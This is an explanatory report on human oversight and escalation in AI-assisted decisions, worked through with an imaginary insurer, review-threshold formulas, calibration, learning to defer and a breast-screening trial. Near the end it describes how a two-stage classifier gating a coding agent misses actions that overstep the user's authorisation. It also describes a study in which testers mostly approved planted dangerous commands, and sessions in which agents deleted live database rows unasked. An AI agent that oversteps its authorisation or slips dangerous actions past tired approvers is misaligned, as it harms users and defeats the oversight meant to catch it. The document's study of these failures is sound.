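# Human oversight and escalation in AI-assisted decisions, and how confidence grows with repeated performance

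## How a decision passes through people and AI

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch an AI system in use and to step in when it goes wrong. Much of this work is now part of ordinary business decisions. A system recommends granting a loan or refusing an insurance claim, and an employee approves the recommendation, changes it, sends it to a senior colleague, or never sees it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. The paper considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system rarer or less severe.

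### One claim at an imaginary insurer

An imaginary insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and an AI system recommends paying or refusing each one. Two per cent of the recommendations, or 200 a month, are wrong. A wrong decision costs €400 on average. The insurer bears that loss when it pays a claim it does not owe, and the customer bears it when the insurer refuses a claim it does owe. A human review of one claim costs €10, which covers fifteen minutes of a claims handler's time at €40 an hour.

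Without any review, the 200 errors cost €80,000 a month, or €8 per claim. Reviewing every claim costs €100,000, which is more than the errors cost, even if the reviewers catch every one. An insurer may have other reasons to review every claim, such as legal duties, but on these figures it can save money only by choosing which claims to review.

For example, a customer claims €1,800 for a kitchen floor ruined by water and uploads a form, photographs and a plumber's invoice. The AI system processes these together with the policy and recommends refusal, on the grounds that the pipe had leaked for months and the policy excludes slow leaks. A sorting rule then determines who sees the claim. This insurer's rule sends every recommended refusal above €1,000 to a reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. A recommendation to pay €300 would take effect without review.

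The reviewer opens the invoice and finds two dates on it. The pipe burst on 3 March, but the system had picked up the date of an older repair, so the reviewer rejects the recommendation. A reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI recommended is called an override. The reviewer is still unsure whether the policy covers the floor as well as the pipe and has no authority to settle it, so the reviewer sends the claim to a senior adjuster. Passing a case to someone with more authority, knowledge or time is called escalation. The adjuster decides to pay, and the insurer stores the documents, the recommendation, the version of the system, and what each person did and why. This record is called the audit trail, and someone can later use it to reconstruct and check the decision.

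Two months later, an analyst reading through the overrides notices that fourteen of them involve invoices with two dates. The insurer reopens the smaller refusals that nobody had looked at, pays the customers it had wrongly turned away, and gets the supplier to repair the fault. Gaube and colleagues would place the reviewer and the analyst in different layers of oversight. The reviewer checks single outputs in real time, while the analyst does systemic oversight, which means watching aggregate results in order to change the system or the procedure around it. Without the analyst, the kitchen floor claim would still have been corrected, but the small claims would have gone on being refused. Gaube and colleagues also include a compliance layer, for people who enforce regulations and contracts.

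The reviewer could help only because certain conditions held. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz summarize what an overseer needs: enough control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Any of these could be missing at the insurer. If the screen shows the recommendation without the invoice, the reviewer can't find the second date. If only a manager can reverse a refusal, finding the date changes little. And a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason not to open the invoice. Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of poor design creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

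### Four arrangements and their costs

In the same seminar report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists the forms human involvement can take. A person may approve the AI's output, which practitioners call a "human in the loop", or monitor the process with the power to intervene, a "human on the loop". Monitoring may cover every output or a sample, and someone may also examine an output only after the affected person contests it. For the insurer, there are four main arrangements. The table assumes that the insurer selects 1,500 claims for approval, employs one full-time monitor, or samples 500 finished cases at random.

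| Arrangement | Human time per month | Cost per month | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 2,500 hours | €100,000 | All 200, before they take effect |
| Approve selected decisions | 375 hours | €15,000 | Only those among the 1,500 selected claims |
| Watch and intervene | 160 hours | €6,400 | Faults that show up in the flow of decisions |
| Sample afterwards | 125 hours | €5,000 | About 10, after they take effect |

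Approving every decision takes about sixteen full-time employees, and every customer has to wait for one of them. In return, a person has the chance to stop each wrong recommendation before it takes effect. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer catches. At d = 0.75, reviewers catch 150 of the 200 errors, and the other 50 still cost €20,000. The rate may fall below 0.75 by the fourth hour of a shift, because attention tends to decline as reviewers work through more approvals.

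The value of selective approval depends almost entirely on which claims are selected. If the insurer picks its 1,500 claims at random, they contain about 30 errors, worth €12,000, and reviewing the claims costs €15,000. If it can pick 1,500 claims that contain 100 of the errors, the same €15,000 could prevent up to €40,000 in losses. The remaining 100 errors go through with the 8,500 claims that nobody reviews.

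Live monitoring takes little staff time because the monitor does not examine individual cases. Ten thousand claims in 160 working hours is about one a minute, which is too fast to read the files. The monitor can see that refusals have doubled since Tuesday's software update, or that the system has paid the same invoice five times, but the wrong refusal of the kitchen floor claim would have looked like any other refusal. The monitor also has to intervene before the action is complete. If payments leave the bank overnight, the monitor has until evening to stop them; if they leave at once, there is much less time. Someone also has to know how to stop the system. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs, and 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In the full results,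 according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed.

Sampling claims after they are decided does not prevent errors in them. The insurer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it may struggle to recover money it should not have paid. The €5,000 mainly buys an estimate of how often the AI is wrong across all claims, based on ten errors in 500 randomly chosen files. Selective approval cannot provide this estimate because the insurer picks those claims for being unusual, and neither can complaints, because customers contest refusals but seldom report overpayments. An insurer that approves selected claims therefore has good reason to sample the rest as well.

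### Trust, reliance and a system that deserves trust

These arrangements govern what people are supposed to do, but what they actually do depends partly on what they think of the AI. In everyday language, people confuse trust, reliance and whether the AI deserves trust. Trust is a person's belief that the AI will perform well. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or rejects its output. Whether the AI deserves trust depends on how well it performs on the task at hand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe.

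People's trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A reviewer with forty files waiting may follow a system they think little of, while another who trusts it a great deal may still open every invoice because the rules require it. An organisation also can't judge how good the system is from either trust or reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that people may misperceive a system's trustworthiness, so a poor system can still score high on a trust questionnaire.

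Organisations want appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Counting how often people agree with the AI measures neither. A reviewer at the insurer who approved all 10,000 recommendations without reading them would agree with the AI every time and be right in 98% of cases, without improving any of the decisions.

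Suppose a second reviewer reads every file, correctly overrides 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations, and mistakenly overrides 300 of the 9,800 right ones. This reviewer can clearly tell good recommendations from bad, yet the month ends with 350 wrong decisions (50 missed and 300 newly made), compared with 200 for the reviewer who read nothing. With 150 errors caught, the reviewer breaks even at 150 mistaken overrides, about 1.5% of the right recommendations. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer mistaken overrides a reviewer can make before the results are worse than with no review. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat error detection as a less demanding goal than what they call synergy, where people intervene on wrong outputs, leave good ones alone, and at best the pair outperforms both the person and the AI working alone.

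Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. A reviewer who confirms the refusal even though the invoice with the March date is on screen may be showing this bias. If the reviewer never received the invoice, the same wrong decision results from missing information, and a warning about bias would not help. The opposite tendency, discounting advice because a machine produced it, is called algorithm aversion.

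Few studies directly measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, though much has been written about trust in AI. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. In 20 of them, the participants were novices. An insurer's reviewers do the same job every day and know the policies, so their reliance on AI may well be better or worse than a novice's.

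### How common defined review procedures are

*AI Adoption Research* (2026) is based on a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses, conducted in early 2025 for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Of the businesses using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs, 67% reported a significant amount, and only 2% reported none. Much of this checking probably consists of reading a draft before sending it, because 85% of these businesses used AI to process or generate text and just 7% used agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

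ISACA asked a question that more closely matched the arrangements above. Thirty-six per cent of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% that people intervene only when alerted. Another 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. Among European respondents, the share reporting approval before execution was slightly higher, at 40%. These figures reflect employees' impressions, and an employee can truthfully report that people approve most actions without knowing whether the approvers read what they approve.

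More organisations check AI outputs than have rules about when to check them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) asked whether organisations had defined processes to determine how and when AI outputs need human validation. Of the "high performers", 65% said yes, compared with 23% of the others. High performers were the roughly 6% of respondents who credited AI with significant value and at least 5% of operating profit. Weighted by the size of the two groups, that comes to about a quarter of organisations using AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between the groups a year later. Neither survey can establish that defined review causes better returns. Companies that earn a lot from AI have presumably given it more consequential work, and that alone would lead them to write rules.

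Insurers appear to be cautious with generative AI. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds were using it, mostly for internal work and with what EIOPA describes as strong human oversight. About half had a dedicated AI policy. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that far fewer had comprehensive AI governance, and that agents were involved in only 84 of the 957 uses insurers reported. An insurer that let AI settle claims without a person would currently be automating more than most of those surveyed.

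### When the results stay good

Human review can shrink even when an organisation starts cautiously. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 after it introduces AI, while its review team stays the same size. If the team can check 100 files a week, the share it reviews falls from 10% to 2%, though nobody has decided that the AI's performance justifies less review. The article argues that an organisation that reduces review because of reliable performance should be able to show evidence of that reliability.

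That demand is sensible but hard to meet. Suppose the imaginary insurer has people approve every claim for six months, and they correctly override about 100 recommendations each month. The AI could be wrong 1% of the time with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 2% of the time with reviewers missing half. The monthly report would look the same either way, and the finance director would ask why the company still spends €100,000 a month on review. By then the reviewers have each approved thousands of sound recommendations and may already be reading faster than they are supposed to. This raises the questions of whether people should check less after months of good results, and whether they do.

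## Choosing which cases a person must examine

The imaginary insurer needs a rule for deciding which claims are worth a reviewer's time. Engineers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s, and the basic rule takes a few lines to derive.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong about a particular claim, L the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and d the detection rate. Without a review, the expected loss on the claim is pL. A review costs c, and because the reviewer catches an error with probability d, it saves dpL on average. The review therefore pays when dpL is greater than c, or

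p > c / (dL).

With the insurer's €10 review, €400 loss and perfect reviewers (d = 1), the threshold is 10/400, or 2.5%. If reviewers catch only half the errors, it rises to 5%. The average claim has a 2% chance of error, so it falls below both thresholds. Worse reviewers should see fewer claims because a review that misses half the errors takes just as long as one that finds them all.

The threshold is lower for claims where an error would lose more money. If reviewers catch three quarters of the errors, checking the €1,800 kitchen floor claim is worth the cost once the chance of error passes 0.7%. For a €300 payment, the chance must pass 4.4%.

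Someone also has to decide whose losses count. The customer bears the loss from a wrong refusal, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would set L near zero for refusals and review hardly any of them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, measures the cost of an undetected error as the business lost when customers leave. On that measure, a wrong refusal costs the insurer nothing if the customer never finds out.

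The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. Suppose they wrongly override a share f of the AI's correct recommendations, and each of these mistakes also costs L. A review then pays only when dpL is greater than c + f(1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > (c/L + f) / (d + f).

In the earlier example, the reviewer who made 300 mistaken overrides has a d of 0.75 and an f of about 0.03. Those overrides raise the reviewer's threshold from 3.3% to 7.1%.

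One kind of wrong decision may also do more harm than the other. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study an AI that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, while a prediction of "too warm" needs review only once that chance exceeds one third. An insurer could likewise set different review thresholds for refusing claims and for paying them.

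Yu and colleagues also show that handing a group of cases to people raises accuracy only if people are right more often than the AI on those cases. In their test, the AI was right on about 93% of the days selected for review, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

The formula simplifies by treating d as the same for every claim, although a confusing file that misleads the AI may well mislead the reviewer too. It doesn't account for delay or for what the insurer learns about the AI from each review. It also assumes that reviewers have time for every claim above the threshold. Yu and colleagues show that when they don't, it is best to rank the cases by expected saving and work down the list.

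### Whether the confidence score can be believed

To apply the threshold, the insurer needs p for each claim, and the obvious source is the AI's own confidence. A score of 97% implies a 3% chance of error only if the AI is right on about 97% of the claims that receive this score. This match between the AI's stated confidence and how often it is right is called calibration.

An AI can be calibrated on average without helping to decide which cases a person must examine. If the insurer's AI gave every claim a confidence of 98%, its average confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but the scores would not distinguish one claim from another. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, so that the confidence given to a case must match the actual frequency within its group. A calibrated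 score is more informative about a single claim when the groups are finer.

A badly calibrated score sends the wrong claims to people. Suppose the AI gives 500 water-damage claims a 1% chance of error when 10% are wrong, and gives 1,000 windscreen claims a 5% chance when only 0.5% are wrong. With a threshold of 3.3%, the insurer spends €10,000 reviewing windscreen claims to find five errors worth €2,000, while 50 water-damage errors worth €20,000 go through unreviewed. If the AI had been overconfident by the same amount everywhere, the insurer could have moved the threshold to compensate. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that a score often only needs to put cases in the right order. Here the order is wrong, so no single threshold will fix the problem.

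Language models vary considerably in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The insurer's rule would let an answer with 98% confidence through without review because the stated chance of error is only 2%, yet nearly one in five of Sol's answers was wrong.

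The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much wider on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model put its average chance of success at 62% but settled about 10% of them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. This makes confidence less useful for choosing which cases to escalate, because the difficult cases are the ones people most need to see. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

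Averages can also hide large errors. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals and content moderation. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan cases and 27 points too high for one group of moderation cases.

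The same experiment gives a reason not to let the AI choose its own threshold. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to escalate only below about 53% accuracy, while the closely related GPT-5-nano tended to escalate below about 91%. Neither had any information about costs. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason more, its share of cost-optimal choices rose from 65% to 87%. An insurer can avoid the problem by having the AI supply only the score and using ordinary software to apply the threshold.

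To check calibration, the insurer can group past claims by score and count how many recommendations in each group were right. It needs claims whose correct outcome is known, including claims that no reviewer saw at the time. Each monthly random sample contains only about ten errors, so the insurer will need many months to collect enough errors to compare the groups.

### Chow's rule and the share of cases automated

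Chow's rule is the classic answer in pattern recognition to when a machine should decline to decide. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best way to reject doubtful inputs and the general relation between errors and rejections. The machine should reject an input whenever the probability that its best answer is right is below 1 minus the cost of a rejection, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. For the insurer, a review costs 2.5% as much as an error, so a claim goes to a person when the AI's confidence is below 97.5%. This is the review threshold for a perfect reviewer, expressed as the probability that the AI is right.

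Applying Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the probability of the best answer is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a rejection costs 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8. The insurer's scores therefore need to be most accurate around 97.5%. If the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

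Each threshold leaves the AI a share of the cases to decide alone, and it gets some of those wrong. Plotting the error rate among those cases against their share for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The table shows five points on such a curve for the insurer. It assumes that the AI can rank claims so that the riskiest 500 contain 60 errors, the next 1,000 contain 40, the next 2,500 contain 50 and the last 6,000 contain 50. It also assumes that reviewers catch three quarters of the errors they see and never override a correct decision.

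| Claims reviewed | Share automated | Error rate among automated claims | Monthly cost of reviews and remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0% | €80,000 |
| 500 | 95% | 1.5% | €67,000 |
| 1,500 | 85% | 1.2% | €65,000 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 0.8% | €75,000 |
| 10,000 | 0% | – | €120,000 |

Reviewing 1,500 claims is cheapest. The next 2,500 each have a 2% chance of error, below the 3.3% threshold, so reviewing them costs more than it saves. Chow found that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) concludes from this that the first rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove fewer and fewer.

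Operators usually start from a maximum error rate, such as 5%, instead of a cost, and automate as many cases as that limit allows, according to Sun et al. (2026) in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. The number of cases they can automate depends heavily on the confidence score they use. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared scores for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a set of science questions. With a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words, the model could answer under 1% of the questions while keeping its error rate at 10%. With a score from the model's check of its own answer, the share rose to 46%. The gain was modest on questions that test truthfulness, and the paper warns that a self-check can do harm by giving wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

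### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case handed to a person. But a claims handler may be excellent at water damage and poor at foreign medical bills, while the AI is the other way round. Learning-to-defer methods estimate which cases the person and the AI each handle well. In their basic form, the AI hands over a case when the person's probability of being right is greater than the AI's confidence in its own best answer.

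Suppose the AI is 90% sure about a foreign medical bill, and the handler gets 80% of such bills right. Chow's rule sends the bill to the handler because 90% is below the 97.5% threshold. Learning to defer leaves it with the AI because the handler is more likely to get it wrong. The basic form of learning to defer counts only errors and ignores the cost of the handler's time.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the method back to Chow's 1957 work on machines that could abstain. In 2018, Madras and colleagues modelled what happens after the machine abstains. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the first training objective that provably leads to the best combination of classifier and rule for choosing which cases go to a person. The training data must include people's decisions on cases with known answers, and an insurer may not have such data.

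Even with such data, the sorting model is hard to get right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person outperforms the AI and where the AI outperforms the person. This is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe, as when a handler rings the plumber to ask about the second date on an invoice.

A person's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They propose giving the sorting model the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, so that it can send fewer cases as performance drops. Their method outperformed standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the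 experts were simulated. An insurer would struggle to use this method because it rarely finds out within the hour whether a claims handler was right.

Leaving the whole decision to either the machine or the person can be a mistake. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task in which the machine sees one feature of a case and the person sees another, and neither can always find the right answer alone. The insurer's reviewer sees both the file and the recommendation, and so has a chance to combine them.

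It is also unclear how often the extra modelling is worthwhile. In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues built a model that estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signal, and it ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did. However, Chow's rule with plain confidence cost 0.42 review units a day, less than the 0.57 for the six-signal model. Two adapted forms of learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31, more than the 0.60 for a fully automatic rule that took costs into account. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 12 other prediction models, the six-signal estimate did better than plain confidence on six. The adapted methods used a fixed AI and simulated reviewers, so these results don't establish how well learning to defer works in general. Even so, a calibrated confidence threshold would be a sensible first option for an insurer to try.

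### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Some cases should go to a person whatever the score. For a €40,000 fire claim, the review threshold at d = 0.75 is one error in 3,000. The insurer sees about 200 errors a month across all its claims, so it cannot realistically show that its scores are accurate at that level. A rule that a person examines every claim above a certain amount is safer than relying on the score.

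Irreversible decisions need similar treatment, because the usual estimate of L assumes that the mistake can be corrected. If the insurer refuses emergency repairs after a storm and the roof then collapses, paying the claim later won't undo the damage.

Confidence scores can be unreliable for novel cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar cases have different right answers or the model has learned the wrong pattern, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common models learn only how to tell one class from another, not how to tell whether a new case resembles the old ones. Such a model can give a high confidence score to the first claim for a type of heating system that did not exist when the supplier trained the model.

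Yu and colleagues handle novelty by measuring how far each day's data lie from the training data. If a day lies further out than 95% of the training days did, their rule sets the chance of error to at least 50%. When they moved the AI to ten other river stations, the rule flagged every day for review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The rule detected that the new data were unfamiliar to the AI, but it didn't identify which days were dangerous.

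Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that run several models on the same case and make no prediction if the answers conflict. A second model might have extracted the March date from the plumber's invoice, and the conflict would have flagged the kitchen floor claim. But if both models depended on the same faulty document reader, they would have given the same wrong date.

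### A sorting rule in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a rule for sorting mammograms by risk, with outcomes that doctors could check years later. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading supported by the AI system Transpara, which gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the scans in the AI group. The 0.7% that the AI failed to score went through standard double reading.

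*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

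| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval excludes a larger one. The rise in sensitivity is stronger evidence of a benefit.

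The rule worked because the AI gave most of the cancers the same score, and few scans received that score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, analysed results for the first 80,033 women. In the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found were in the 2,875 scans with a score of 10. Only six were in the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in every 5,000 scans.

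At least one radiologist read every scan in the MASAI trial, which compared one reader with two on the lower-risk scans and never tested having none. If nobody had read the scans scored 1 to 7, the radiologists would have avoided another 30,000 readings in that first analysis but missed the six cancers they found in those scans. An insurer that lets low-risk claims through without human review therefore can't cite MASAI as evidence that this is safe.

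The radiologists also used their own judgment. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged as extra-high-risk. Besides sorting the scans, the AI marked suspicious areas on those with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see the scores. Lång and colleagues intended this because they expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers if they knew a scan was high-risk. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks and visible scores.

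The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

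### A two-stage filter for an agent's actions

Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks the user to approve these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sorting system that replaces most of these requests. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder do too, and the user can later inspect and reverse them. A language model used as a classifier checks every other action before it runs.

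The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need this slower reasoning, which takes more computation.

Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

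The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent was overeager, meaning that it tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%. The second stage can only release actions the first has blocked, so it cannot catch what the first missed, and it wrongly releases some of what the first caught. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

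In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it into this mistake. It also uses rules that block actions by type, covering irreversible deletion and changes to shared resources.

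When the system blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. The system stops the agent and escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. An insurer could use a similar second stage to filter flagged claims before they reach a reviewer, but it would have to accept that some real errors would be filtered out along with the false alarms.

Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had turned off approval, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves every action. It reports that users accept 93% of manual approval requests, though we can't tell from that rate alone how many users review them carefully.

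## How well reviewers catch AI errors

To test whether people read what they approve, researchers have slipped errors into material that programmers and doctors were reviewing. In most of these tests, the reviewers let through many errors that they had the means to catch.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

The reviewer of the kitchen floor claim sees a recommendation to refuse it because of a slow leak before opening any documents. The reviewer then tends to read the file to see whether that answer fits. It fits fairly well, because a ruined floor looks much the same after a slow leak as after a burst pipe. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer on later judgment anchoring. Advice from a person can have the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy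 fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Errors are also rare. A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on each claim checks 32 in an eight-hour day. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer encounters about one error every day and a half. All the other checks end in agreement, and so do those in which the reviewer misses an error. Unless someone finds the mistake later, the reviewer can't tell from a week's results whether they were careful.

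A reviewer can agree with the AI in one click, but to disagree they have to open the documents, write down a reason and perhaps ring the plumber. On an average claim, a full check costs more than it saves, so skimming is reasonable. But the insurer's sorting rule is meant to send reviewers the claims that are worth checking, and they may skim those out of habit. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

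Responsibility can also feel shared. The reviewer knows the AI has processed the file and an auditor may look at it later, while the auditor assumes the reviewer read it. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registration, lists this diffusion of responsibility, fatigue and time pressure among the suspected causes of automation bias. The trial measured how much wrong advice hurt physicians' diagnoses, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

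### One dangerous command per session

Before Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, it measured how often people catch dangerous commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study of 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect on the computer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

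Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic two-stage classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The automatic check stopped 937 commands and missed 116. Testers stopped six of those 116, so putting a tester behind the check would have raised the total stopped to 943. If testers had caught the missed commands at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 17. Commands that look harmless to the classifier probably tend to look harmless to people too, which makes a human reviewer a weaker backstop than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

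The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

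The study may exaggerate how careless people are in their own work, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted folder would not have harmed them. However, people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. Because the study used a single command, it also doesn't show how people behave after they catch an error. A programmer who has just stopped the agent from wiping a database would probably read the next twenty requests closely.

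The automatic check's 89% detection rate also calls for some caution. The commands in this test were clearly dangerous, and in Anthropic's earlier test the same kind of two-stage system missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A fair comparison would also count safe commands wrongly blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100% on detection. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default.

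Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this, but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own study suggests that this will help only if they read those requests very differently from routine ones.

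### Single requests and whole plans

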